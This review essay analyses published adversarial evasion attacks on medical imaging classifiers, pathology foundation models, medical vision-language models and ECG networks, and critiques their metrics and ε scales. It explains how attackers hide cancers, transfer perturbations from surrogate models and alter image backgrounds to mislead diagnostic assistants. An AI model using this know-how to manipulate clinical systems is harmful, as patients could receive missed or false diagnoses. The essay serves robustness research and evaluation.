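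The main text of the study doesn't give the pixel scale for ε = 0.02. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the limit was about five grey levels, and if they ran from −1 to 1, it was about two and a half. Either limit was generous, since Ma and colleagues later needed only 0.3/255 to reduce a chest X-ray classifier's accuracy to 0.6%. Finlayson's zero accuracies show that the limit was large enough, but not how small it could have been. Because every classifier fell to zero, the test also doesn't show which was more fragile. Comparing them would take a series of attacks with increasing ε.

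### CT, mammography and MRI

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Deep Learning Models for Oncologic Images*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) trained a separate classifier for each of three kinds of scan used in cancer care and attacked each classifier with three gradient-based methods.

The most damaging attacks lowered the CT classifier's accuracy from 75.4% on unaltered images to 25.6%, a loss of 49.8 percentage points. The mammography classifier lost 52.9 points, falling from 76.4% to 23.5%, and the MRI classifier lost 87.3 points, falling from 93.6% to 6.3%. These losses are 66%, 69% and 93% of the classifiers' original accuracy. The most accurate classifier also lost the most, but three models trained on different images are too few to establish a general pattern.

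Joel and colleagues then trained the classifiers on correctly labelled adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. This raised accuracy under attack by up to 42.9 points for CT, 35.7 for mammography and 73.2 for MRI, but it helped less against stronger attacks. The largest gains may not have come against the most damaging attack. Even if they did, accuracy under that attack would have recovered only to 68.5% for CT, 59.2% for mammography and 79.5% for MRI, between 7 and 17 points short of the original figures.

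All these figures come from the preprint. The peer-reviewed version, *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, appeared in March 2022. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, gives accuracies of 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI at ε = 0.004. These are within half a percentage point of the preprint's lowest values and probably come from the same experiments. If so, and if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by about one grey level was enough to cause most of the loss in accuracy.

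### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer architectures have not solved the problem. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) studied classifiers that look for malaria parasites in microscope images of single blood cells. Such classifiers may have to run on a phone or a cheap portable device, so the researchers compared MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, with two vision transformers, ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and learns how they relate. The researchers also compressed Swin-Tiny from 110 to 28 megabytes by storing many of its weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit decimals. They had hoped that this rounding would also protect the classifier from attacks.

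In *DFU-GCNet*, Bhuiyan, Rahman and colleagues (2026) designed a convolutional network that distinguishes diabetic foot ulcers from healthy skin. They tested it with the single-step attack FGSM.

| Task and classifier | Accuracy, unaltered | ε in units of 1/255 | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria, MobileNetV3 (Hasan and colleagues) | 96.3% | 7.65 | PGD, 20 steps | 0% |
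| Malaria, 8-bit Swin-Tiny (Hasan and colleagues) | 97.9% | 7.65 | PGD, 20 steps | 0% |
| Malaria, 8-bit Swin-Tiny (Hasan and colleagues) | 97.9% | Not given with the result; tests went up to 25.5 | FGSM | 68% |
| Malaria, 32-bit Swin-Tiny (Hasan and colleagues) | 98.0% | Not given with the result; tests went up to 25.5 | FGSM | 15% |
| Foot ulcer, DFU-GCNet (Bhuiyan and colleagues) | 97.2% | 5.1, if pixels run from 0 to 1 | FGSM | 96.2% |
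| Foot ulcer, DFU-GCNet (Bhuiyan and colleagues) | 97.2% | 7.65, if pixels run from 0 to 1 | FGSM | 94.8% |

The malaria study reports the 8-bit model's accuracy on unaltered images as 97.90% in one place and 98.04% in another, a difference too small to matter here. ViT-Tiny's accuracy also fell to 0% under PGD. Hasan and colleagues cite a similar result for lung CT from Yinusa and Faezipour, whose classifier's accuracy fell from 98.91% to 4.00% under PGD.

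The malaria classifiers stayed accurate despite ordinary image faults. Under the heaviest blur tested, Swin-Tiny was 98.2% accurate and MobileNetV3 was 95.9% accurate. Swin-Tiny also withstood perturbations computed on MobileNetV3, and its 8-bit version kept 81% accuracy even at an ε of 25.5/255. The attacker needed gradients from Swin-Tiny itself, or from a very close copy, to reduce Swin-Tiny's accuracy to zero.

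### Weak attacks and small losses

At face value, the table suggests that the foot-ulcer network is far more robust than any model Hasan's group tested. Bhuiyan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They say the network's "global context" blocks, which combine information from the whole image, make it rely on the wound's shape instead of easily corrupted pixel patterns.

The evidence for this is thin. The test set was 211 images, 20% of 1,055. The network classified 205 correctly when they were unaltered (97.16%), 203 under the weaker attack (96.21%) and 200 under the stronger one (94.79%), a net loss of two and five images. The same paper also reports 98.12% accuracy on held-out images, so its two estimates for unaltered images differ by about as much as the weaker attack changed the result. The robustness results cover only the new network, so they can't show that its design was the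 cause.

The choice of attack is the larger problem, because FGSM can fail on a classifier that PGD defeats easily. The 8-bit Swin-Tiny kept 68% accuracy after FGSM, so a study that tested only that attack could have reported a promising defence. After 20 small PGD steps, its accuracy fell to zero. The published foot-ulcer results don't show whether that network would fail in the same way.

Hasan's group blames gradient masking for the misleading FGSM result. Rounding to integers gives the model a staircase shape, with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so measuring the slope once is of little use. But this explanation doesn't quite fit their written procedure, in which they computed the gradients on the 32-bit model, which has no such staircase, and then gave the same altered images to both versions. If they followed that procedure, the gap between 15% and 68% shows that a one-step perturbation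 carries over poorly from a model to its rounded copy, while the PGD perturbation carries over completely. Either explanation supports the warning about testing only with FGSM.

Even an iterated attack may stop too early. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers and found that 14 had used potentially strong attacks, but with very few steps and small budgets. In one series of their own experiments, accuracy under attack rose from 3.84% to 8.06% when they increased the budget ε from 0.5/255. True worst-case accuracy can't rise with ε, because every perturbation that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one, so the search must have missed perturbations that would have worked. They suspected that 25 steps of PGD were too few to search the larger space.

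### The scale of ε, and rounding

The foot-ulcer study gives ε as 0.02 and 0.03 but does not state the pixel scale. Such values are most often read on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make them about five and eight grey levels. That scale may not apply here, because the researchers also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.60 and report that accuracy only fell to 96.68%. On a scale from 0 to 1, that noise would have a standard deviation of 153 grey levels, enough to obscure most of the picture.

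Many developers standardise pixel values before giving them to a network, subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. With the constants that Hasan's group used, one unit on the standardised scale is only about 57 grey levels. If the foot-ulcer team added its perturbations after a similar step, ε = 0.02 was a little over one grey level, and the attack was between a fifth and a quarter as large as it first appears.

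The malaria figures are less ambiguous because the procedure keeps altered pixels between 0 and 1 and uses steps of 2/255. But the images were also standardised, and if the perturbation was added afterwards, the 7.65/255 in the table would shrink to about 1.7/255. A paper can avoid this ambiguity by giving ε in grey levels and stating where in the processing it applies.

Rounding to whole grey levels may also erase a very small perturbation, such as Ma's at 0.3/255. Ghamizi and colleagues used budgets as low as 0.5/255, right at the limit of what rounding removes. But X-ray and CT files often store 12 bits per pixel, which gives 4,096 levels, so a change of 0.3/255 spans nearly five of them. Such a perturbation might remain in the original scan and disappear when a program converts the scan to 8 bits. To find out, experimenters have to save the altered image in the format that the classifier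 will receive and reload it before counting the errors.

### What the percentage counts

Joel's CT result can yield at least three headline numbers. The classifier got 754 of every 1,000 scans right before the attack and 256 after it. This example assumes that the attack never turned a wrong answer into a right one.

- Accuracy fell by 49.8 percentage points.
- The attack succeeded on 498 of the 754 scans that the classifier had got right, a success rate of 66%.
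- The classifier was wrong on 744 of all 1,000 scans, which some studies would call a success rate of 74.4%.

The last figure includes among the attacker's successes 246 scans that the classifier had already got wrong without an attack. Ghamizi and colleagues describe this way of counting as the usual definition in the field. Hasan's procedure skips any image that the 32-bit model misclassified before the attack, so an attack with no effect would leave that model's accuracy at 100% rather than 98%. The two methods give the same result when an attack brings accuracy to zero, and differ most for classifiers that make many errors without an attack, such as the CT and mammography models.

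The number of possible answers also matters. Nine of the 16 papers in Ghamizi's review tested classifiers with two classes, although a single chest X-ray can show several diseases at once. Each of the 16 used only one collection of chest X-rays. To see what these limits leave out, Ghamizi's group attacked models that score 18 diseases, using images from three collections and models trained on several more.

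Under a PGD attack at 1/255 with 25 steps, one model still ranked the right disease first on 13.8% of chest X-rays from the collection it was trained on, 34.4% from a second collection and 3.3% from a third. Another model, with the same architecture but different training X-rays, scored below 2% on all three. When the researchers compared the three highest-ranked diseases instead of only the first, a different model was the most resistant on the first collection. They concluded that earlier claims of a 100% success rate for PGD on chest X-rays were "far from true".

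That conclusion probably goes too far. Picking the top disease out of 18 is a different task from answering yes or no, so the results don't contradict Finlayson's finding of zero accuracy. Some accuracy may also have remained because the attack's search was incomplete. When Ghamizi's group changed the attack to aim for diseases that rarely occur together with the real one, the model that had kept 13.8% accuracy dropped to 2.7%. But there is good evidence for their broader point that the loss can be several times larger or smaller with a different model or collection of images.

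### A reported fall from 92% to 40%

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Soberano and Condes, 2025) reports that the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network for medical images from 92% to 40%. JSMA makes large changes to a small number of influential pixels. The figure is unreliable, even though the drop is well within the range of the other studies and the paper reports confidence intervals and significance tests.

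The paper lists among its limitations that the study rests primarily on "theoretical models and simulated success rates" instead of real patient data. It describes 10,000 radiology images but doesn't name a collection, and it gives no ε for the attacks that need one, so nobody could repeat the experiment from this description.

The numbers in the text also conflict with those in the results table. The text gives a 42% loss for a heart-tracing model under PGD, but the table gives 26% for that model and 42% for the imaging model. The text gives a drop of about 30% for a clinical language model under FGSM, but the table gives 16%.

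The results for defences are stranger. With adversarial training, accuracy is 75% before the attack, 62% after it and 89% once the defence is in place. The paper reports this as an improvement of 14 points, which is the gain over the 75% measured before the attack. The defended model would therefore have to do better under attack than the original did on untouched images. The paper calculates the improvement the same way for all four defences it studies. Real defences usually reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, and a gain of this kind would need much stronger evidence than a simulation.

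### How accuracy can hide missed cancers

Suppose a screening programme examines 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer, using a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The classifier detects 90 of the cancers and misses 10. Of the 9,900 healthy people, it clears 8,910 and raises a false alarm for 990. It is therefore correct for 9,000 people, an accuracy of 90%.

| | Cancers caught | Healthy people cleared | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
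|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90 of 100 | 8,910 of 9,900 | 90.0% | 90% | 90% |
| Attacker hides every detected cancer | 0 of 100 | 8,910 of 9,900 | 89.1% | 0% | 90% |
| Attacker turns every cleared person into a false alarm | 90 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 0.9% | 90% | 0% |

An attacker who hides all 90 detected cancers lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, to 89.1%, but sensitivity falls to zero because the programme no longer detects any cancers. An attacker who instead makes the classifier flag every healthy person lowers accuracy by 89 points without causing any more missed cancers. This second attack would be expensive and would frighten patients, but staff would notice it on the first morning.

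The programme's staff might not notice the first attack, which hides every detected cancer, for a long time. The classifier normally flags 1,080 people in 10,000, and under this attack it flags 990. In a batch of 1,000 people, the count would fall from 108 to 99, but chance alone commonly moves it by about 10. Changing the result for a single patient would change accuracy across the whole programme by a hundredth of a percentage point.

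How much such an attack lowers the reported accuracy depends on how common the disease is in the test set. The malaria collection contains equal numbers of infected and uninfected cells. If half of the 10,000 people had cancer, the same attack on the same classifier would hide every detected case and lower accuracy from 90% to 45%. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, at the clinic's decision threshold, avoids the problem because neither measure depends on how common the disease is.

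Those two measures still count all mistakes of one kind equally. Ghamizi and colleagues point out that mistaking one lung disease for another does less harm when both need similar treatment. An attack that swaps two such diseases can lower a classifier's accuracy as much as one that hides a collapsed lung.

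## How much is lost when the attacker cannot see the model?

An attacker who doesn't know a classifier's weights can't run FGSM, PGD or the Carlini and Wagner attack on it directly. The damage depends mostly on how well the attacker can imitate the hidden model. In published experiments on medical images, the damage ranges from a drop of about 0.01 in AUROC to a complete reversal of the model's ranking of images.

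### Three ways around hidden weights

The most studied method is to train or download a surrogate model for the same task, compute the perturbation on it, and rely on that perturbation transferring to the target. In the earlier logistic classifier example, transfer depends on how often the two models' weights have the same sign. FGSM moves each pixel according to the sign of the surrogate's weight, which lowers the disease score if the target's weight has the same sign and raises it if the sign is opposite. When the signs agree on 75% of the pixels, half of the effect cancels out. An attacker who knew the weights needed an ε of 0.76/255 to bring that film's score down to the 0.5 threshold. With 75% agreement, the attacker needs about 1.5/255, and with 60%, about 3.8/255. At 50%, the perturbation works no better than random noise. A rough copy of the target can therefore be enough if the attacker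 makes a larger change to the image.

An attacker who can send queries may instead estimate the slopes by changing the image slightly, submitting it to the target and seeing whether the score changes. Testing one pixel at a time would take more than 50,000 queries in the example, and each one-level change would shift the probability by only about six millionths. Changing many pixels at once in a random pattern, and keeping the patterns that lower the score, takes far fewer queries. Even so, a random change of one grey level per pixel typically shifts the probability by about 0.001, which rounding the score to two decimals would usually hide. If the system returns only a label, small changes reveal nothing until the image is close to the decision threshold, so the attacker needs a different search method and usually more queries.

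The attacker can also look for a universal perturbation, a single pattern to add to every image. For a logistic classifier, the best pattern for hiding disease is the same on every film because it depends only on the signs of the weights. A deep network's slopes differ from film to film, so the attacker has to search for a pattern that works on average over many images, as Brown and colleagues did for their patch. The attacker then doesn't need to see a patient's image in advance or compute anything for it. If the weights are secret, the pattern must also transfer from one model to another, and a pattern that works on many images may still fail to do so.

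Most of the medical evidence comes from experiments in which the attacker never queries the target model. These experiments are easier to run, but they may understate what an attacker could do with an account on the system and time to query it repeatedly.

### What makes a surrogate close enough

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested which similarities matter by training pairs of classifiers that differed in known ways and attacking one with perturbations computed on the other. The classifiers were trained to detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs (from a public collection of 88,702), 14 kinds of finding on chest X-rays (from one of 112,120), and the spread of breast cancer to lymph nodes in small images of tissue (from one of 327,680).

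The researchers used two convolutional architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. They split the training images in half so that no patient appeared in both halves. Some networks started from random weights and others from weights already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs. Such pretraining is common in medical imaging because it often improves accuracy and shortens training.

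They set ε at 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about two and a half grey levels. This was the largest change that still looked subtle to them on all three kinds of image. As a control, they randomly shuffled the pixels of each perturbation. The shuffled versions lowered AUROC by no more than 0.01 at this ε, so almost all of the attack's effect came from how the perturbation's pixels were arranged.

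The table gives the target's AUROC, averaged over FGSM and PGD and over both architectures.

| Starting weights | Architectures | Surrogate's training images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target | No attack | None | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained | Same | Same as target's | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained | Different | Same as target's | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
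| Target pretrained, surrogate random | Different | Same as target's | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Random-start target | No attack | None | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both random | Same | Same as target's | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both random | Same | The other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Both random | Different | Same as target's | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Both random | Different | The other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
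| Both random | Different | A quarter, from the other half | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The pretrained retinal classifier did worst, with its AUROC falling from 0.94 to 0.00 even though the attacker never used its weights. Attacks made with a surrogate of a different architecture still lowered its AUROC to 0.24, but when that surrogate had started from random weights, the AUROC fell only to 0.86. On this task, guessing the target's pretraining correctly mattered more than the choice of architecture.

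Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks resemble each other because they keep some of what they learned from ImageNet. Identical starting weights may also help when the architectures match, but this can't be the whole explanation, since transfer also increased between different architectures. Transfer increased more where pretraining improved AUROC more, which also fits their suggestion. On retinal images, pretraining raised AUROC by 0.08 and increased transfer a lot. On chest X-rays, it raised AUROC by 0.03 and increased transfer less. On lymph nodes, it didn't improve AUROC and made transfer weaker.

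Three tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, and the same researchers also found a result that doesn't fit it. With a tenth as many training images, pretraining lowered the lymph-node classifier's AUROC before any attack, from 0.81 to 0.79, but still made the classifier slightly more vulnerable.

Transferred attacks also did less damage when the surrogate and the target were trained on different data. With the same architecture for both models, the lymph-node classifier's AUROC under attack was 0.67 when the surrogate was trained on different patients, compared with 0.41 when it was trained on the same ones. The transferred attacks of Finlayson and colleagues were close to the best case for an attacker who cannot see the model, because the surrogate and the target had the same architecture and the same kind of pretraining.

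The experiment probably understates how much private data protects a model. Both halves of the data came from the same collection, with the same mix of cameras and the same labelling. A model trained on scans from a company's own partner hospitals would differ more from an outsider's surrogate. However, FGSM and PGD were not designed to transfer between models, and attacks that were might succeed more often under the same conditions.

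The results for small training sets need some care. A retinal classifier trained from random weights on 3,906 images scored 0.61 without an attack and 0.60 under attack, but 0.61 isn't far above chance, so the small drop is weak evidence that the classifier resists attack. The lymph-node classifier, trained on 14,892 images, provides stronger evidence. It scored 0.81 without an attack and 0.78 when the surrogate had the same architecture. The pretrained retinal classifier, also trained on 3,906 images, scored 0.88 on unaltered photographs but fell to 0.13 when the attack used a surrogate trained on other patients.

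### An attack confined to the lesion

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, tried to improve transfer by choosing where and how to disturb the image. Their method uses a segmentation network to outline the lesion and changes only the pixels inside the outline. On a validation set of skin images, the predicted and true outlines had a Dice overlap of about 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers train a second network against a surrogate classifier to generate the perturbation.

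Restricting the change to the lesion generally means changing each pixel more. In the logistic example, where every pixel matters equally, an attacker who could change only a fifth of the film would need five times the ε. The method relies on real classifiers being much more sensitive to the lesion than to its surroundings.

A class activation map shows which parts of an image, as represented in a layer inside the network, count most towards the correct diagnosis. Li and colleagues train the generator to make the altered image's map as different as possible from the original's. They expect the attack to transfer to other networks because networks tend to learn similar intermediate features, even if they combine them differently at the end. To keep the change hard to see, they also penalise differences in texture, measured by comparing each pixel's brightness with that of its eight neighbours.

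They tested the method on public collections of skin lesion images and retinal photographs, and report that it transfers better and is better concealed than earlier attacks. These comparisons don't establish how much the attack would harm a hospital's classifier, which also depends on whether the classifier's training images and pretraining differ from the surrogate's, as they did in Bortsova's experiments.

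### A success rate that barely changes with ε

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, measured transfer on a larger scale. They tried seven attacks at five values of ε on tissue images, skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays. They computed perturbations on each of four convolutional networks and tested them on all four, then did the same with three vision transformers. They had 3,500 results, one for each combination.

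Besides the attack success rate, they measured how much each attack damaged the image. One measure was the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. They also recorded the overall size of the perturbation and the signal-to-noise ratio.

As ε rose from 2/255 to 32/255, the black-box success rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for the convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% for the transformers. The correlation between success and any measure of picture quality never exceeded 0.17 in absolute value. Curl and colleagues conclude that the success rate alone doesn't show how much an attack degrades the picture, because a nearly invisible perturbation and an obvious one can have the same success rate. This is a fair criticism of many studies, which would be better if they also reported picture quality.

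Still, a perturbation 16 times larger should clearly help the attacker. In Bortsova's experiments, the retinal classifiers' AUROC under transferred FGSM fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when ε grew fivefold. The flat rates more likely come from the set-up. Curl's group used networks with ImageNet weights and didn't train them further on the medical tasks. They counted every misclassified image as a success and reported no accuracy without an attack. A network that has never learned to tell nine types of tissue apart will misclassify most images anyway. Random guessing is wrong 89% of the time with nine equally common classes, 86% with seven and 80% with five, and many of the reported success rates are close to these figures.

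The chest X-ray results also look suspicious. Attacks on the transformers succeeded 100% of the time whether or not the attacker knew the target's weights, as would happen if the transformers had been wrong on every image before the attack. So the success rate may not show how many of the errors the attacks caused, which is a more basic problem than picture quality.

The study's strongest black-box attack combined gradients from several networks and succeeded 92.3% of the time, compared with about 81% for each of the others. The paper describes the combination as including every network in the family, which would include the one under attack. If so, the attacker used the target's gradients, and the 92.3% isn't a black-box result.

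### Do large pretrained models resist better?

Many developers of pathology software now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained sometimes on millions of slides. The model turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the developer trains a small classifier on them. One might hope that so much pretraining would keep a faint pattern in the image from disturbing the features.

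Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, found one fixed pattern that disrupts several pathology foundation models. They computed it on only one of them, UNI2-h, using 900 small images of colorectal tissue. The search adjusted the pattern to make each altered image's features point in as different a direction as possible from the original's. The search took about 13 minutes on one workstation.

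They then added the pattern to new images and tested it on UNI2-h and six other vision-transformer foundation models: Virchow, Virchow2, Prov-GigaPath, H-optimus-0, H-optimus-1 and H0-mini. They also tested it on two convolutional networks built for pathology, KimiaNet and CSCO. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h, used to compute the pattern | Colorectal tissue, nine types | 97.4% | 12.3% |
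| Virchow2 | Colorectal tissue, nine types | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | Colorectal tissue, nine types | 96.4% | 48.7% |
| KimiaNet | Lung and colon tissue | 92.8% | 46.9% |
| CSCO | Lung and colon tissue | 83.1% | 20.0% |

Guessing among nine tissue types would be right about 11% of the time if the types were equally common, so UNI2-h retained almost none of its ability to tell them apart. Random noise with the same limit hardly affected any of the foundation models. On a separate collection of six tumour types, the pattern lowered the models' accuracy by 16.1 to 51.6 percentage points.

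The limit on changes to the image was 20 grey levels, which is large by the standards of this field and nearly eight times Bortsova's limit. Wang and colleagues call the altered colorectal images almost indistinguishable from the originals, but they mention "clear visual perturbations" in the six-tumour collection. The accuracy losses grew steadily as the limit was raised, so these figures can't be applied to a perturbation of two or three levels.

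Wang's group points to two things the models share to explain why one pattern works on so many of them. The pattern contains dark specks that resemble cell nuclei, which any pathology model has to respond to. It also has a visible grid that lines up with the small squares into which a vision transformer divides its input. The specks might explain the losses of KimiaNet and CSCO, but the grid can't, because these are convolutional networks, which don't divide images this way.

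Wang's group also computed a separate perturbation for each image, using UNI2-h and its classifier. These lowered accuracy to 0% on the images they were made for, but when the researchers added them to other images, accuracy was still 95.0%. To keep the universal pattern from fitting UNI2-h too closely, the researchers had randomly hidden parts of it and blocked some gradients while searching for it. Without these measures, the pattern did more damage to UNI2-h and less to the other models. Similar overfitting may also explain why FGSM transferred better than the more thorough PGD in Bortsova's retinal experiments.

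Diagnosis from a whole slide, which combines many small images, lost less accuracy. Wang's group tested an assistant that answers questions about slides, this time with a pattern computed on the assistant's own image encoder, so the attacker knew part of the model. The assistant's accuracy at predicting whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors fell from 79.3% to 60.6%, but its accuracy across all tasks fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. The group takes this as evidence that the errors accumulate over a slide. A five-point loss fits better with much of the disturbance averaging out, although an assistant that is right only about half the time also has less accuracy to lose.

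These experiments provide little evidence that size or extensive pretraining protects a model. On the lung and colon images, at least one foundation model fell to about 22%, close to the figure for the smaller CSCO. The comparison doesn't control for size or training, so it can't establish that foundation models are weaker either.

Foundation models create an exposure that older classifiers didn't have. All seven can be downloaded, and the search for the pattern never used the small classifier that turns features into a diagnosis. If a hospital trains its own classifier on top of UNI2-h and keeps the weights secret, an attacker can still compute the pattern without them. The relevant result for this hospital is therefore 12.3%, the one for the model on which the pattern was computed.

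### When the output is a written diagnosis

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. There is no decision threshold to cross and often no fixed list of labels, so experimenters have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) had to make this decision when they tested their attack, MedFocusLeak, on six such models in *When Background Matters*.

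MedFocusLeak used four public image encoders of the CLIP type, trained to match pictures with captions, as surrogates. The attack outlines the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis and leaves it unchanged. It then changes pixels by up to 16 grey levels in ten squares of background, so that the squares' features resemble those of a picture with a false finding written on it. It also shifts the surrogate's attention, meaning the weight it gives to different parts of the image, from the diseased area to the altered background.

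This is the opposite of Li and colleagues' lesion-only method. If both sets of claims hold up, an attack can work with or without changing the pixels that show the disease. Ghosh's group expects its method to be weaker on pathology slides, where tissue often fills the frame and leaves little background to alter.

To judge success, the researchers asked each model the same question about the original and the altered image. Another language model compared the two answers and gave a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 or more means a critical detail changed in a plausible way, for example from mild to severe narrowing of an artery. The score was close to 0 if the answer about the altered image described a different kind of scan or introduced an unrelated finding. The table gives the results for chest X-rays, including those for two unnamed commercial models released in 2025.

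| Model attacked | MedFocusLeak | Best of five earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BioMedLlama-Vision, medical | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| InternVL, general | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| QwenVL, general | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| First commercial model | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Second commercial model | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| MedVLM-R1, medical | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The scoring instructions assign 0.2 to 0.3 to an answer whose medical meaning hasn't changed, so an attack that did nothing would still score well above zero, and 0.46 can't be read as success on 46% of the films. The paper calls its measure a score in some places and a success rate in others, and gives no cut-off for success. If the figures are plain averages, and a typical failure scored 0.25 and a typical success 0.85, then 0.46 would mean success on about 35% of the films, 0.38 about 22%, and the 0.80 for BioMedLlama-Vision about 92%.

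The judge was also not given the correct diagnosis. It measured only whether the answer had changed, so an attack that turned a wrong answer into a right one could score as highly as one that hid a tumour. There are no scores for images with harmless random changes to compare against. Language models may word a finding differently or give it different weight after a trivial change, so without that comparison we can't tell how much of the 0.46 came from the attack.

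Some other evidence suggests a real effect. On QwenVL, the score for the full set of images rose from 0.43 to 0.57 and then 0.74 as ε increased from 4/255 to 8/255 and then 16/255. When the researchers left out the step that shifts attention, the score at the highest ε dropped to 0.55. Unstable answers alone would not easily explain either the rise or the drop. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, also compared the answers and rated their potential for harm. The average rating was 3.94, on a scale where 3 is mildly misleading and 5 is likely to cause a serious diagnostic error.

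Ghosh and colleagues attribute the lower scores of MedVLM-R1 and one of the commercial models to their training in step-by-step reasoning. The cause could instead be that these models' image encoders are less similar to the CLIP surrogates, which would fit the pattern in Bortsova's results. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Model size is a less convincing explanation, because a specialised medical model had a lower score than either of the large commercial ones.

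### What secret weights are worth

Keeping a model's weights secret protects it only to the extent that outsiders can't build or download a similar model. Secrecy may offer very little protection to a classifier with a standard architecture, ImageNet pretraining and public training images. The retinal classifier of this kind had an AUROC of 0.00 under attack. The randomly initialized retinal classifier's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.80 when the attacker's surrogate model had a different architecture and was trained on fewer, different patients. If a classifier is built on a public foundation model, most of its weights are already public.

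Bortsova and colleagues therefore advise developers of systems that someone might want to manipulate to withhold the architecture, the starting weights and the details of the training data. They would still have developers publish how they tested the system and on what data, so that buyers can judge whether it is safe. They also suggest using uncommon architectures and relying less on pretraining and public images, but only where this doesn't reduce accuracy much. Giving up pretraining lowered the retinal classifier's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.86. That drop affects every patient, whether or not their images are attacked, so it seems worth accepting only if attacks are common.

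This kind of secrecy is also easy to lose, because staff change jobs, documents leak, and a hosting company may already have the weights. It protects even less if the attacker can query the model, since they can try a few versions of an altered image first and need only one to work. Without queries, they can't check whether a perturbation has transferred before submitting the image. A provider can limit and log queries, as Ghosh and colleagues note, and for a model with a well-known design this may help more than hiding the weights.

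## Do the attacks work on heart tracings, patient records and clinical text?

Evasion attacks work on heart tracings and patient records, though in published experiments they usually change a smaller share of answers than attacks on images do. There is much less evidence for clinical text. Each of these inputs restricts the attacker in a way that an X-ray doesn't. Faint speckle on an X-ray can pass for ordinary graininess, but a heart tracing has to stay smooth, and a laboratory value has to be plausible for a patient. An attacker can't slightly alter a diagnosis code or a word, only replace it with another.

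### Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage over time. A classifier receives it as a list of numbers, and an attacker can change each one slightly, as with pixels in an image, so PGD can be applied to ECGs without modification. But PGD shifts many values by the full +ε or −ε, which adds square-wave patterns of flat offsets and sudden jumps that a heart doesn't produce.

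Han, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, solved this by building smoothness into the search. Their preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), gives the altered tracing as

x′ = x + (1/m) · (u ∗ K₁ + u ∗ K₂ + … + u ∗ Kₘ)

Here x is the original tracing and u is a raw pattern with one value for each moment. Each K is a bell-shaped set of weights, and u ∗ K replaces every value in u with a weighted average of that value and its neighbours. The formula averages the results over m bell widths. An average of numbers between −ε and +ε stays in that range, so the smoothed perturbation is still within the budget.

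Han's group started from a PGD perturbation, then ran PGD again on u with the smoothing in place to find patterns that still raised the loss once smoothed. Smoothing an ordinary PGD perturbation afterwards would be simpler, but neighbouring values of opposite sign would cancel, removing much of the effect.

The 8,528 recordings came from a public competition in 2017. Each lasted from 9 to about 60 seconds and belonged to one of four classes: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. The researchers attacked a 13-layer convolutional network whose weights they knew. It was 88% accurate on the three classes other than noise. For atrial fibrillation, they counted only a change to "normal" as a success, and for the other classes they accepted any wrong label.

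The attack changed the answer for 74% of the test tracings that the network had classified correctly, which would leave an accuracy of about 23%. The ε was 10 in the recordings' own units. The preprint doesn't convert that to volts, so it can't easily be compared with an ε in grey levels.

Two clinicians, one of them a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, then looked at 250 pairs of original and altered tracings. On average, they put both tracings in the same class for 246.5 of the pairs. They also tried to pick out the altered tracing in 100 pairs for each method. They found 95% of those made with ordinary PGD but only 62% of the smoothed ones. Guessing would find 50%. The preprint calls the smoothed tracings indistinguishable from the originals, which is a little too strong, since two people guessing would do this well less than once in a thousand tries. But the clinicians could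 compare each altered tracing with its original, and a cardiologist normally couldn't.

Han and colleagues also tested whether their perturbations were rare. They made 1,000 versions of one altered tracing by adding random noise and smoothing the change again, and the network misclassified all of them. Across the test set, the network still misclassified 87.6% of the successfully attacked tracings after noise was added. An attacker therefore doesn't have to reproduce a perturbation exactly. But the added noise was smoothed, so it was gentler than the jagged interference that a patient's muscles can add to a real recording.

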